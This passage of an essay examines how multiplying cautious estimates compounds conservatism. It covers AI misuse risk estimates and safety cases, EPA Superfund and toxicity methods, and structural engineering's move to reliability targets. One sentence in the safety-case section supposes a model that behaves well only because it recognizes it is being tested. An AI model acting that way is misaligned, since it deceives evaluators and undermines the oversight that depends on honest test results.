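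The stacked figure stays at 0.72 in the last two rows, but it exaggerates less because correlation increases the real risk of a very bad outcome. If the correlation is 0.5, the true 95th percentile is 0.18, so a developer with a limit of 0.1 would be right to hold the model back.

The cyberattack study offers some evidence that the second row is not the closest to a real AI model. Murray and colleagues found that the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage contributed similarly to the uncertainty in the total. If the factors were also independent, this would be close to the worst case for compounding.

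The factors are probably not independent, though. If a model is more capable than its developer thinks, its help will probably be decisive more often, and word of its usefulness may attract more attempts. A single mistake about the model's ability would then affect several factors. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, although more people might try an attack that is more likely to work. Some factors could also move in opposite directions. If a developer puts its best safeguards on its most dangerous models, a high chance of decisive help will go with a low miss rate, and stacking conservative estimates will overstate the risk even more.

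Errors shared across estimates are different from dependence between the steps of an attack. The steps depend on each other because a hacker can't steal files without first getting into the network. An analyst can handle that by estimating the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded, as the cyberattack study does. The probabilities then multiply correctly, but the analyst may still have overestimated or underestimated all of them for the same reason. The study partly allows for this by taking all the factors in each simulated outcome from the same expert, so that a generally pessimistic expert's high estimates stay together.

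### When the 95th percentile is too low

Multiplying high-percentile estimates can greatly exaggerate a risk. Calculating the 95th percentile of the total avoids this problem, but that figure isn't always cautious, because the expected value can be higher.

Suppose the developer wants to estimate the damage per year in dollars. It adds a fifth independent factor, the average damage per incident, with a median of $1 million and a log standard deviation of about 3.5. The developer is very unsure about this factor, giving a 5% chance that the average is above roughly $300 million and a 1% chance that it is above $3 billion. The total log standard deviation is now about 4, because the squared log standard deviations add to about 4 + 12 = 16.

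The median loss is $1,000 a year, the 95th percentile is about $720,000, and the average is about $3 million. A developer that prepared for the 95th percentile would be preparing for only about a quarter of the average loss.

For a lognormal quantity, the 95th percentile is the median multiplied by *e*^(1.645σ), and the mean is the median multiplied by *e*^(σ²/2). The mean grows faster with σ because its exponent contains σ², and it exceeds the 95th percentile when σ is greater than 3.29. Most of the mean then comes from outcomes in the top 5%, and the 95th percentile does not measure how bad those outcomes are.

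Stacking conservative estimates doesn't solve this problem either. The five 95th percentiles multiply to about $215 million a year, roughly 70 times the expected value. This covers the average loss, but only by accident, and it would be just as inflated if the average were modest. A developer that cares about average losses should estimate the average directly.

Estimates of AI risk show some of this lopsidedness. In the human experts' estimates for ransomware, the expected value of the total risk was above its 75th percentile. For a lognormal quantity, that requires a log standard deviation of at least 1.35. The true uncertainty may well be greater, because the experts gave ranges for average values instead of describing rare disasters separately. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates the total risk where extreme outcomes matter most, and recommend modeling such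 outcomes separately.

Narrowing the uncertainty can also lower an expected value when the typical case has hardly changed. For most of the nine scenarios, a language model played the part of several experts. In two scenarios, the estimated risk was lower with current AI than without it, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI had, which left out some of the high values that had raised the average. A difference between two risk estimates can therefore come from their ranges, so it helps to compare those before concluding that the danger has changed.

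### Assuming independence without evidence

The usual way to calculate a total percentile is Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor, multiplies the values, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the result exceeds a given level. For the four-factor example, this would give the true 95th percentile of 0.027, but only because the example specifies that the factors are independent. If their real correlation were 0.5, the same simulation's estimate would be too low by a factor of nearly seven, and the developer would release a model that it should have held back.

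Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, shows how much can depend on the assumption of independence, using an example with just two lognormal quantities. One has a median of 2 and the other a median of 5, and neither is very uncertain. A simulation that treats them as independent gives a 6.5% probability that their product exceeds 14. If nothing is known about how the quantities are related, the true probability could be anything from 0 to 25%.

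Running the simulation with every possible correlation doesn't cover that range either, because correlation describes only one simple kind of relationship. Even with perfect positive correlation, the product exceeds 14 only about 13% of the time. To reach 25%, the top quarter of one quantity has to be paired with the top quarter of the other in reverse order, so that the highest values of one occur with the lowest values in the other's top quarter. Nearly every pair in that group then has a product above 14. For the same reason, a correlation of zero doesn't prove that two quantities are independent.

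Multiplying high percentiles doesn't guarantee a result at a high percentile. In Ferson's example, two quantities at about their 87th percentiles have a product of 14. If the quantities are related in the worst possible way, 14 is only at the 75th percentile of the product, so the result is less cautious than either input. Such a relationship is unlikely in practice.

Multiplying true maximums, by contrast, gives a true upper limit. If one quantity can't exceed 0.4 and another can't exceed 0.5, their product can't exceed 0.2, however they are related. Ferson gave an online group of risk analysts a problem with these maximums and with minimums of 0.2 and 0.3. Of the 55 who replied, about two-thirds gave the range from 0.06 to 0.2, and almost a third suggested a probabilistic method instead. Most of those who suggested a probabilistic method assumed that every value within each range was equally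 likely and that the two quantities were independent. This gave them a distribution concentrated around the middle, although nothing in the problem justified it.

The lognormal distributions in the misuse example are assumptions too. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya report in *Whereof one cannot speak* that a major criticism of probabilistic risk assessment is that analysts often lack the distributions it requires. Developers know even less about rare misuse of new models than most analysts know about their subjects, so a precise percentile from a simulation can make developers seem to know more than they do.

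Ferson and Long (1995), in *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments*, propose calculating the highest and lowest results possible under any relationship between the factors. By their definition, a conservative method must not systematically underestimate the risk or report less uncertainty than the data justify. A simulation that assumes the factors are independent can do both. Their method avoids these errors, but it may produce a range, such as 0 to 25%, that is too wide to support a decision. Even so, knowing that the answer depends on how two factors are related lets a developer study that relationship instead of refining the estimate of each factor.

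One reasonable objection to Ferson's position is that he treats probabilities as frequencies in the world, while many experts treat them as degrees of belief. On that view, a developer that has considered how the factors are related and believes they are independent can use that belief in a simulation. But many analysts assume independence because it is convenient or because their software does so by default, and neither is a reason to believe it.

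### Conservative claims in a safety case

Developers may also combine cautious estimates in a written argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep misuse below a chosen limit. The developer pays testers to try to get past the safeguards, then uses how long they take to estimate how many real attackers would give up.

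Almost every step of the argument is meant to be cautious. The testers should be more competent on average than the inexperienced attackers they represent, and the developer should estimate the delay from account bans conservatively. Experts should also give cautious estimates of the number of attempts, the damage from a success, and how the chance of success grows with the time an attacker spends. The calculation also rests on six simplifying assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". It multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage, so caution in each estimate compounds.

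Multiplying conservative estimates is sensible when the goal is only to show that a risk is below a limit. If every input is at least as high as its true value, the result is too, and no one has to work out how the errors are related. But if the result is above the limit, the developer can't tell whether the model is dangerous or the inputs were too cautious. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and placing an unnecessary burden on AI companies. It would help to give a best estimate alongside the cautious one, and to choose a total margin in advance and divide it among the inputs.

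Multiplication can also make a safety case look weaker than it is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses methods that assign a confidence level to each claim and multiply these levels together. Every additional claim lowers the result, so a thorough case can end up with less confidence than a careless one. Twenty claims at 95% confidence each would give an overall confidence of only 36%.

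Multiplying the confidence levels of individual estimates can understate confidence in the overall estimate. In the four-factor example, the chance that all four factors are below their 95th percentiles is 0.95⁴, or 81%, which is the confidence a developer using this method would report. Yet the chance that the overall risk is below the product of those percentiles is 99.95%. One factor can exceed its cautious estimate without pushing the overall risk above that product, because the other three are usually well below theirs.

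The claims may not be independent either. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* considers an argument that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The same team and budget may cover monitoring, revising the safety case and taking the model offline. If the team finishes one task quickly, it has more time for the next, so a delay at one step does not necessarily mean missing the seven-day limit.

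Other claims in the example safety case have no such margin, including the claim that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes the test, the measured strength of the safeguards may be wrong by an unknown amount. The high estimate of the number of attempts was not meant to compensate for that error.

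## Compounded conservatism in chemical and toxic-waste regulation

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has been multiplying cautious estimates since the 1980s, while AI developers are new to the practice. Much of the argument between the EPA's critics and defenders concerns Superfund, the program Congress set up in 1980 to clean up toxic-waste sites. Assessors estimate how much the contamination at a site adds to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. According to *Should Environmental Engineers Trust Risk Assessments?*, the EPA can base its cleanup standards on any added risk from one in a million to one in 10,000, and its regional offices often act inconsistently.

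### From contaminated water to a cancer risk

Suppose a chemical has leaked into a well. An assessor first estimates the average daily dose for someone who drinks the water:

dose = (C × IR × EF × ED) ÷ (BW × AT)

Here C is the concentration of the chemical, IR is how much water the person drinks a day, EF is the number of days of exposure a year, ED is the number of years of exposure, and BW is body weight. AT is the number of days over which the assessor averages the dose, which for cancer is a 70-year lifetime. The assessor then multiplies the dose by a slope factor, the added lifetime risk of cancer for each unit of daily dose.

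In its 1989 guidance, the EPA tells assessors to set some exposure inputs high and leave others at their averages. The table applies this method to an invented chemical.

| Input | EPA's choice | Cautious value | Typical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 95% upper confidence limit on the average | 0.010 mg per liter | 0.006 mg per liter |
| Water drunk a day | 95th percentile, or the 90th if that is all there is | 2 liters | 1 liter |
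| Years of exposure | High percentile | 30 | 9 |
| Days a year | Every day | 365 | 365 |
| Body weight | Average | 70 kg | 70 kg |
| Slope factor | 95% upper confidence limit | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| **Added lifetime risk** | | **1 in 82,000** | **1 in 2.3 million** |

The cautious result is 28 times the typical one, but only part of that gap comes from uncertainty. Some people do drink two liters a day from the same well for 30 years, and their dose is almost seven times the typical person's. The EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund (RAGS) Volume III* (2001) calls such differences between people variability and distinguishes them from uncertainty, which better data can reduce. Uncertainty about the concentration and the slope factor accounts for the remaining factor of about four. A critic who calls the whole 28-fold gap an exaggeration is partly objecting to the EPA's choice of whom to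 protect.

The EPA uses average body weight because a very small person is unlikely to drink the most water. It also caps the concentration estimate at the highest measurement, because with few samples the upper confidence limit can be higher than any measurement. Having few samples still tends to make a site look more dangerous, which gives whoever is paying for the cleanup a reason to collect more data.

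The slope factor usually comes from studies of animals given very high doses. Assessors fit a curve to the results, extend it down to the low doses that people receive, and take the steepest low-dose slope that the data don't rule out at 95% confidence. Nichols and Zeckhauser reported in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that this last step usually doubled or tripled the estimate. The EPA's assumption that risk falls in proportion to dose had a far larger effect, often giving estimates hundreds or thousands of times higher than other models that also fitted the data.

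The assumption about future land use has no percentile. The EPA tells assessors to assume that people will one day live on a site if that seems possible, and GAO's *Risk Assessment Process and Issues* (1993), a summary of testimony by congressional auditors, confirms that the agency generally did so. If nobody ever lives there, the assessor has estimated the risk to a resident who will never exist, however carefully they chose the other inputs.

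### How high is a reasonable maximum?

Superfund decisions are based on the "reasonable maximum exposure", which the EPA defines as the "highest exposure that is reasonably expected to occur at a site". It should be well above the average but still possible. Assessors used to calculate an average case and an upper-bound case. The EPA replaced both cases with this single case in 1989 because the upper bound could be higher than anyone's possible exposure, while the average was too low for much of the population. The new definition applies to the combined exposure, so some inputs have to stay below their maximums.

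*The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, by Burmaster and Harris (1993), argues that the EPA's methods overshoot this definition. They accepted the agency's two goals: the risk remaining after cleanup should be between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and no more than 5–10% of the people who might be exposed should face a higher risk than the goal. But they objected that the recommended methods and inputs compound, so the cleanup protects people far more than these goals require.

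To gauge the size of the problem in the well example, suppose that 10% of people drink more than two liters a day and 10% stay for more than 30 years, that both quantities are lognormal with the typical values as medians, and that they are independent. Someone who drinks two liters a day for 30 years is then at about the 96th percentile of exposure, with a dose only 12% above the true 95th percentile. If the assessor uses the 95th percentile for both inputs, the estimated dose is at about the 99th percentile, nearly twice the true 95th percentile.

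The cautious concentration and slope factor raise the estimate further. If the high values for both are 95th percentiles, the final risk estimate is at about the 99.6th percentile, 3.5 times the true 95th-percentile risk. So Burmaster and Harris's objection holds in this example, though the exposure inputs contribute little to the overestimate. The EPA acknowledged in 2001 that its single-number method doesn't show where a result falls in the risk distribution, so a "reasonable maximum" might be the 90th percentile, the 99.9th, or something else.

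### Dividing by ten, and by ten again

For most harms other than cancer, toxicologists assume that a small enough dose does nothing, because the body can repair minor damage. National Academies' *Hazardous Waste Site Management* describes the reference dose as a level below which no harm is expected. Regulators usually start from the highest dose that caused no observed harm in an animal study. They then divide it by an uncertainty factor, typically ten, for each gap in the evidence:

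- people may be more sensitive than the animals;
- some people are more sensitive than others;
- the study may have been much shorter than a lifetime;
- even the lowest dose in the study may have caused harm;
- important studies may be missing.

The first two factors make up the hundredfold margin, which dates from the 1950s. If rats tolerated 50 mg per kilogram a day in a three-month study, the first three factors give a reference dose of 0.05 mg per kilogram a day.

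Multiplying these factors compounds caution in the same way as multiplying high percentiles. Suppose the true adjustment for each gap is probably about 3 and has a 5% chance of exceeding 10. If the three gaps are independent and lognormal, dividing by about 220 would give 95% confidence, but the assessor divides by 1,000. For four gaps, dividing by 900 would be enough, but the assessor would divide by 10,000. The EPA has often used 3,000 instead of 10,000 for four full factors because the gaps overlap, but in this example 3,000 is still more than three times the 900 needed.

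However, the factor of ten is a convention, and no one derived it as a 95th percentile. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe a dispute over whether to convert animal doses to human ones by body weight or by surface area. For mice, using surface area makes a chemical look about 13 times as potent as using body weight does. If surface area is the right measure, a factor of ten is too small even before allowing for other differences between mice and people. Three tenfold factors could therefore be far too cautious for one chemical and barely sufficient for another.

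A reference dose also gives no probability of harm. If a family's dose is twice the reference dose, the assessor can say it is too high, but not how many people will become ill, so nobody can compare the benefit of reducing it with the benefit of preventing a cancer. In 2014, the World Health Organization's chemical safety program published a method for estimating that probability. Assessors replace each factor with a probability distribution, combine the distributions, and estimate the dose at which a chosen share of people would suffer an effect of a chosen size. They also report how confident they are in the estimate. Regulators then have to decide openly how many people to protect, from how severe an effect, and with how much confidence. The tenfold factors leave these choices unstated.

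### How caution can misdirect effort

Nichols and Zeckhauser objected mainly that the EPA exaggerates risks unevenly, and tends to exaggerate most where knowledge is poorest. If it exaggerated every risk tenfold, its estimates would still rank hazards correctly. Statistics on car accidents are good, so a factor-of-two disagreement about how many lives air bags would save seems large. Risk estimates for cancer-causing chemicals routinely differ by a factor of 100. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts who considered just two options for each of three assumptions got estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000. Under its usual procedure, the EPA would use the highest of these estimates.

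More research can even make the bias worse. Because assessors use results from the most sensitive species, testing a chemical on a fourth species can raise the risk estimate but never lower it. One chemical may therefore look more dangerous than another only because it has been tested on more species.

Suppose a regulator can afford to control only one of two substances, and each would cost the same to control:

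| Substance | Possible deaths | Expected deaths | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 or 12, equally likely | 10 | 12 |
| B | 40 with a 10% chance, otherwise none | 4 | 40 |

If the regulator ranks by the upper estimate, it chooses B and prevents four expected deaths instead of ten. It would probably never find out, because no one can trace most cancers to a particular chemical. An AI company that ranked dangers by their worst cases could make the same mistake.

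The loss in this example depends on a limited budget. A regulator that could afford to control both substances would waste money at worst. Nichols and Zeckhauser also describe a case in which two chemicals are substitutes, so the budget doesn't matter. The first is known to cause cancer in one person in 10,000 for each year of exposure. The second has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of causing cancer in one person in 1,000. A cautious regulator bans the second, although its expected risk is half that of the first.

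Their real example is the EPA's 1985 decision to reduce lead in gasoline. The agency expected this to bring 150,000 children below potentially hazardous blood lead levels, and possibly to prevent 5,000 deaths a year among middle-aged men. Critics objected that refiners might replace the lead with more benzene, which causes cancer. Assessors had estimated benzene's danger by extrapolating in a straight line from workers' exposures to levels more than 1,000 times lower. For lead, they had counted only harm found in studies at or near the levels people actually encountered, and had left out women and most age groups because the data on them were weaker. Comparing the two estimates could have blocked a clearly worthwhile rule, but it didn't, because even the inflated benzene estimate for service stations was below four cancers a year, and further analysis suggested that the rule would reduce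 benzene emissions overall. The case is good evidence that uneven caution distorts comparisons, though the EPA still made the right decision.

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted regulators to use the expected value instead. If people fear death from cancer more than other deaths, they argued, a regulator should give more weight to each cancer death it prevents, without changing the estimated number of deaths. They took the same view of disasters that kill many people at once. They doubted that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths, but thought that anyone who disagreed should say so when making the decision.

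### Finkel's defense of caution

Adam Finkel, a researcher at the think tank Resources for the Future, accepted part of this. In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* (1989), he gave his own example of misranking. Assessors often assume that someone lives at the edge of a polluting site and is always downwind. This can be nearly true at one site and badly wrong at another, and the two estimates don't show the difference. But Finkel denied that the remedy was to lower the estimates, for four main reasons.

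His first point was that rare high values can dominate an average. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per liter, although only about 20% of homes were above that level. An estimate of 10 would look too high to four in five homeowners, but anyone predicting total lung cancers would need it. The same applies to substance B in the table. If its worst case were 150 deaths instead of 40, its expected deaths would be 15, and ranking by the upper estimate would correctly put it first. A regulator using the most likely outcome, which is no deaths, would put it last.

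This is a strong argument against using the most likely value, but Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed the expected value, which already includes the rare high outcomes. Finkel's argument justifies using the 95th percentile only if the uncertainty is wide enough to raise the average to that level. In his appendix to a 1994 National Academies report, he put the necessary uncertainty at a factor of about 25 in either direction. If every input is that uncertain, multiplying their 95th percentiles gives roughly the expected risk, so the "cascade" of conservatism that critics complain about disappears.

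Whether this applies to Superfund depends on the input. Water intake varies far too little for it to apply, since the 95th percentile in the well example is about twice the average. It can apply to toxic potency, which the slope factor measures. Finkel cites research showing that sampling error alone in a typical animal study can leave a 90% range spanning five orders of magnitude. If that range is lognormal, the average is about 1.4 times the 95th percentile. His argument is therefore strongest for the slope factor, and Burmaster and Harris's objection for inputs that are better known.

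He also defended upper confidence limits with an example from baseball. If a star player gets one hit in his first 20 attempts of the season, his team shouldn't conclude that he has become a bad hitter. Likewise, if 5 of 50 rats develop tumors, the best estimate of their risk is 10%, but the sample is too small to rule out a much higher figure. A standard 95% upper limit is about 20%, double the best estimate and in line with the usual two- or threefold increase that Nichols and Zeckhauser reported.

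Finkel's second reason was that people differ in their susceptibility much more than laboratory rats, which breeders have made almost identical. Nichols and Zeckhauser had already pointed out that some people are less sensitive than average, but these people lower the average risk only slightly, so they don't cancel out the more sensitive ones. If 10% of people are 20 times as sensitive as the typical person, 10% are one-twentieth as sensitive, and the rest are typical, the average risk is 2.8 times the typical risk.

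Assessors also leave out some exposures. Finkel pointed to chemicals that evaporate from hot water while people shower, which can matter more than the water they drink. A National Academies chapter gives the example of mercury from a smokestack. Nearby residents may inhale some, but they could face a greater risk from eating fish from a lake where it has settled. Finkel thought that the caution in estimates might provide a needed margin for such omissions, but it would offset them only by luck. Doubling the estimated intake of drinking water could make up for omitted solvent vapor, but it would exaggerate the risk from a metal that doesn't evaporate.

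Finally, too little protection may be worse than too much. Finkel stressed that society can set a limit on what it will spend to save a life and still prefer, when the risk is uncertain, to err on the side of spending too much. He thought the public clearly had this preference, possibly because deaths are irreversible. Nichols and Zeckhauser would answer that overspending on one hazard can leave a worse one uncontrolled, so either error may lead to deaths. Their objection is decisive when one chemical replaces another, but much weaker when a company pays for a cleanup with money that would never have gone to another safety program.

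### Two appendices to one report

The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, brought both sides together on a committee to review the EPA's methods. The members could not agree on a principle for choosing default assumptions, which assessors use when specific data are missing. Their report, *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), therefore included two opposing appendices.

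Finkel wrote the first appendix, which proposed that the EPA use the highest-risk model among those that knowledgeable scientists consider plausible, and switch to a less cautious one only when scientists generally agree that the old model is no longer plausible. The second appendix, the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, accepts cautious defaults where data are missing but rejects caution as a test for new evidence. Its example is formaldehyde, for which the EPA's default method put the upper estimate of cancer risk at 1.6% for air containing one part per million. Measurements of how much formaldehyde reached the relevant tissue in rats lowered the estimate to 0.28%, and similar measurements in monkeys lowered it to 0.033%, about one forty-eighth of the original figure.

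Each side thought its own rule would encourage research. The second appendix warned that nobody would pay for studies that had to meet such a high standard. Finkel observed that most research money already went to showing that risks were lower than the EPA thought, so if the agency started with a high estimate, that research would correct it. He expected much less effort to go into checking whether a low estimate was too low. The formaldehyde case fits both accounts, because the original estimate was far too high by later standards and someone did the work to correct it.

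Finkel and his opponents were closer than their tone suggests. Both wanted the EPA to report the range of uncertainty, and both accepted cautious calculations for quickly screening out trivial risks. They differed most over how to handle incompatible theories of how a chemical acts. Suppose one theory implies no risk and the other implies a risk of one in 1,000. Finkel would have the EPA use one in 1,000 until scientists reached a consensus. His opponents would tell the decision-maker about both theories and how likely scientists think each one is. Their approach seems better, because the decision-maker can still act on the higher figure but will know how likely it is to be wrong. Finkel was right, though, that a decision-maker who sees only a central estimate can't add a sensible margin to it, because the right margin depends on how bad the plausible alternatives are.

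### What the EPA changed

In 1995 the EPA told its managers that they needed to understand the strengths and limits of each risk assessment and explain them to the public. Two years later it accepted probabilistic methods such as Monte Carlo simulation. The EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* requires adequate data, credible assumptions, and enough openness for others to reproduce the results.

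The 2001 Superfund guidance explains how to apply this to a waste site. Assessors still begin with the single-number calculation and run a simulation only if it might change the decision, because simulations take more time and expertise. If they run one, the decision-maker can choose a reasonable maximum exposure between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles. Choosing a percentile makes the level of caution visible, but the range is wide. For the person drinking from the well, the dose at the 99.9th percentile is about seven times the dose at the 90th.

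The method also has a significant gap, because the EPA allows distributions for exposure in human health assessments but requires a single value for toxicity. A "95th percentile risk" is therefore the risk to a person with very high exposure, calculated from a slope factor that may itself be an upper limit. The simulation doesn't vary toxicity, the input that Finkel and his critics disagreed about most, so it can't show whether the final figure is above or below the expected risk.

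Practice has changed slowly since then. EPA's *Risk Assessment Forum White Paper* (2014) collected methods and case studies to help managers use probabilistic assessments. The same year, the agency updated its standard values for adults to 2.5 liters of water a day, 26 years at one home, and a body weight of 80 kg. These changes nearly cancel out, lowering the calculated dose by only about 5%.

The critics gained political support in May 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It restricts federal agencies' use of "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" to cases where the law requires them or they are otherwise relevant. The order doesn't define "highly unlikely", and an agency that has only a single cautious number can't tell whether that number is highly unlikely. The order therefore arguably makes it more important to calculate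 the whole distribution.

### Which criticisms hold up

The complaint that assessors' technical choices hide value judgments has held up best among the criticisms. The Mercatus Center (2012), a market-oriented research center, repeated it decades after Nichols and Zeckhauser, and Finkel agreed that decision-makers should choose the level of caution openly. He added that a "best estimate" also contains a value judgment, because it too balances the two kinds of error.

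The claim that the EPA greatly exaggerates cancer risks in general is much less certain. The most direct test compares predictions from animal studies with the cancers that people developed. Finkel reported that this comparison was possible for about two dozen substances, including cigarette smoke and vinyl chloride, and that the cautious predictions agreed fairly well with the human data on average. But most of these substances harmed people enough for researchers to notice, so the test is less informative about chemicals that cause tumors in rats and have no visible effect on people. Those chemicals are the most likely to support the critics.

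Evidence from individual chemicals is mixed. The formaldehyde estimate fell sharply as the data improved. When Finkel wrote in 1989, all of the EPA's recent revisions had lowered its estimates, generally by about a factor of ten. The agency had proposed a ninefold reduction for one of these chemicals, the solvent methylene chloride, but government researchers then analyzed the uncertainty and found that a true 95th percentile would have been 1.5 times higher than the original estimate.

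Even if cautious estimates are right on average, they can still rank hazards badly. An agency that overstates one risk tenfold and understates another tenfold has no overall bias, but it will probably spend its money on the wrong one. Finkel's best evidence therefore doesn't refute Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument about priorities. It is harder to say how many lives have been lost because the EPA misranked hazards. Nichols and Zeckhauser cited a review which found that cancer rules cost much more per life saved than safety rules, but the number of lives saved by a cancer rule is estimated with the disputed methods.

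In 1994 Finkel suggested that assessors also calculate central estimates for ranking hazards, and keep the cautious estimates for setting standards. This would prevent the simplest mistakes, such as choosing substance B over substance A, if the central estimate is the expected value. He warned that no single ranking is fully correct, because ranking two risks by their averages can give the opposite order from ranking them by their upper limits.

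## How structural engineering moved from safety factors to reliability targets

Structural engineers choose their level of caution more openly than the EPA does. The committees that write building codes set a target probability of failure for beams and columns, then work out how much margin each load and each strength needs to meet it. Engineers used to rely on a single safety factor, the strength of a structure divided by the load it must carry, which leaves the chance of failure unknown.

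### Why one factor doesn't fix the risk

A beam that can hold 20 tonnes and has to carry 10 has a safety factor of 2. Until the 1960s, codes applied such factors by limiting the stress in a material to a fraction of what it could bear. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history by the engineer Bruce Ellingwood, gives the example of keeping stress below 60% of the level at which a material yields, or deforms permanently. That is a safety factor of 5/3. Code writers chose it from experience, and "no one knew what the risk of failure was".

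The risk depends on how much the strength and the load vary. Two beams of the same design aren't equally strong, and nobody knows how much snow will fall in the next 50 years. The reliability index, β, takes this into account. It is the distance between expected strength and expected load, counted in standard deviations of their combined uncertainty. A common formula is

β = ln(R/Q) ÷ √(V_R² + V_Q²)

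where R is the mean strength and Q is the mean load. V_R and V_Q are their relative spreads, meaning each standard deviation divided by its mean. If strength and load are independent and lognormal, the chance of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ again converts a normal score into a probability.

| | Floor with a steady load | Light roof in the wind |
|---|---|---|
| Mean strength ÷ mean load | 2 | 2 |
| Relative spread of strength | 0.10 | 0.15 |
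| Relative spread of load | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| β | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Chance of failure | 6 in 100,000 | 3 in 100 |

The floor and the roof have the same safety factor, but the roof is hundreds of times as likely to fail. It would need a safety factor of about 4.3 to be as reliable as the floor. (The formula becomes rough when a spread is above about 0.30, and an exact calculation for the roof gives a chance nearer 2 in 100.)

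These spreads are realistic. In a 1980 report for the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), Ellingwood and three colleagues put the relative spread at 0.10 for a building's own weight, 0.25 for people and furniture, and 0.37 for wind. A heavy concrete roof is therefore safer than a light one with the same safety factor and snow load, because more of its total load is its own weight, which engineers can estimate well.

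A single safety factor is most misleading when one load counteracts another. Suppose a tower's weight presses on the concrete at its base with 400 pounds per square inch, while the wind pulls one side upward with 500. The net pull is 100 and the concrete can withstand 200, so the safety factor is 2. But if the wind's pull increases by only 20%, to 600, the net pull reaches 200 and the concrete breaks. The National Bureau of Standards mentions this weakness as an explanation for the collapse of cooling towers at Ferrybridge in England.

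### From Freudenthal to the Eurocodes

Aircraft design in the Second World War suggested that engineers could quantify such uncertainties. According to Galambos's *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (1981), Alfred Freudenthal worked out the basic theory for structures in a series of papers in the 1950s. Around the same time, Soviet engineers wrote a code with several separate factors, and American concrete engineers began discussing a similar code. However, they chose the factors by intuition. *Analysis of partial safety factor method based on reliability analysis* (Salehi, 2019) dates Europe's first probability-based design code, which covered concrete, to 1964.

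Freudenthal's approach was hard to use because it needed the full probability distribution of every load and strength, and engineers seldom had enough data. In 1969, C. Allin Cornell proposed a code that used only means and standard deviations. Lind (1971), in *Consistent Partial Safety Factors*, showed how to calibrate partial factors, which are multipliers applied to individual loads and strengths so that the whole design reaches a chosen reliability. The calibration keeps reliability nearly constant from one member, such as a beam or column, to the next. With Lind's method, a committee could do the probability calculations once, and engineers in design offices would only have to multiply by the resulting factors.

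Canada issued the first steel code of this kind in 1974. Different groups wrote the US codes for steel, concrete and timber, and they might have adopted incompatible load rules even though most buildings combine materials. Pressure for change also came from disasters, including the collapse of an arena roof in Hartford, Connecticut, in a winter storm in 1978. The following summer, Ellingwood brought Cornell and two other specialists to the National Bureau of Standards to develop load factors for every common material.

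Their factors entered the national standard for loads in 1982 and have changed little since. The American steel code adopted them in 1986, and the highway bridge code, published in 1994, followed the same procedure with its own data. Americans call the method load and resistance factor design. The Eurocodes, the European standards for structures, use a similar system, and their base document, EN 1990, dates from 2002.

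### How calibration works

Calibration starts with designs that people already accept as safe. Engineers take members that just satisfy the existing code, collect data on their loads and strengths, and calculate β for each. Galambos estimated the strength of steel beams by combining three ratios of actual to expected values. On average, beams in 41 tests were 6% stronger than theory predicted, the steel was 5% stronger than specified, and the dimensions were correct. The relative spreads of these ratios were 0.07, 0.10 and 0.05, which combine to a spread of 0.13 in beam strength.

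He then compared three designs for the same beam. The old allowable-stress rules required a beam weighing 62 pounds per foot, with a β of 5.6. Newer rules already in the steel code and the proposed rules with partial factors both allowed a beam weighing 50 pounds per foot, with a β of 3.5. The old rules required about a quarter more steel, though the lighter beam would also have been reliable.

The National Bureau of Standards carried out this kind of analysis for steel, concrete, aluminum, timber and masonry, and found very uneven results:

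| Member designed under the codes of the 1970s | β |
|---|---|
| Brick wall in compression, with inspected workmanship | 7.4 |
| The same wall without inspection | 4.7 |
| Steel column | 3.1 |
| Concrete beam in shear, with minimum reinforcement | 2.0 |
| Steel beam in an earthquake, Los Angeles | 1.5 |

Taken literally, these figures mean that the inspected wall has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing in 50 years, while the beam in Los Angeles has about a 7% chance. This difference arose unintentionally, because separate committees picked factors that looked reasonable for their own materials.

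The team at the National Bureau of Standards then chose targets typical of common designs that the profession considered satisfactory. For a building's weight combined with snow or with people and furniture, the target β was 3.0, a failure probability of about 1 in 740. The target was 2.5 when wind was the main load and 1.75 for earthquakes. The team knew that the lower targets for wind and earthquakes needed justifying. It suggested that the profession show that the usual calculations understated safety, explain why less safety was appropriate, accept that the other targets were too high, or raise the standard for wind and earthquakes. Meanwhile, it kept to existing practice, since buildings did not seem to be having problems.

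The last step is to fit partial factors to the target. For the floor and the roof in the first table, a common target of 3.0 would lower the floor's safety factor from 2 to 1.7 and raise the roof's to 3.1. Ideally, every design would have its own factors, but a usable code needs a few fixed numbers. The National Bureau of Standards therefore calculated how strong a member had to be to meet the target exactly under many different mixtures of load. It then searched for the set of factors that minimized the squared differences between these strengths and the strengths the factors would require, giving more weight to common mixtures than to rare ones.

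For weight and occupancy, the resulting rule was

φ × strength ≥ 1.2 × weight + 1.6 × load from people and furniture

where φ, the factor on strength, is about 0.8 for beams. Steel beams on their own would have fitted best with a load factor of 2.1, and one type of concrete beam with 1.6. A shared factor of 1.6 was more practical, and a lower φ for steel made up most of the difference.

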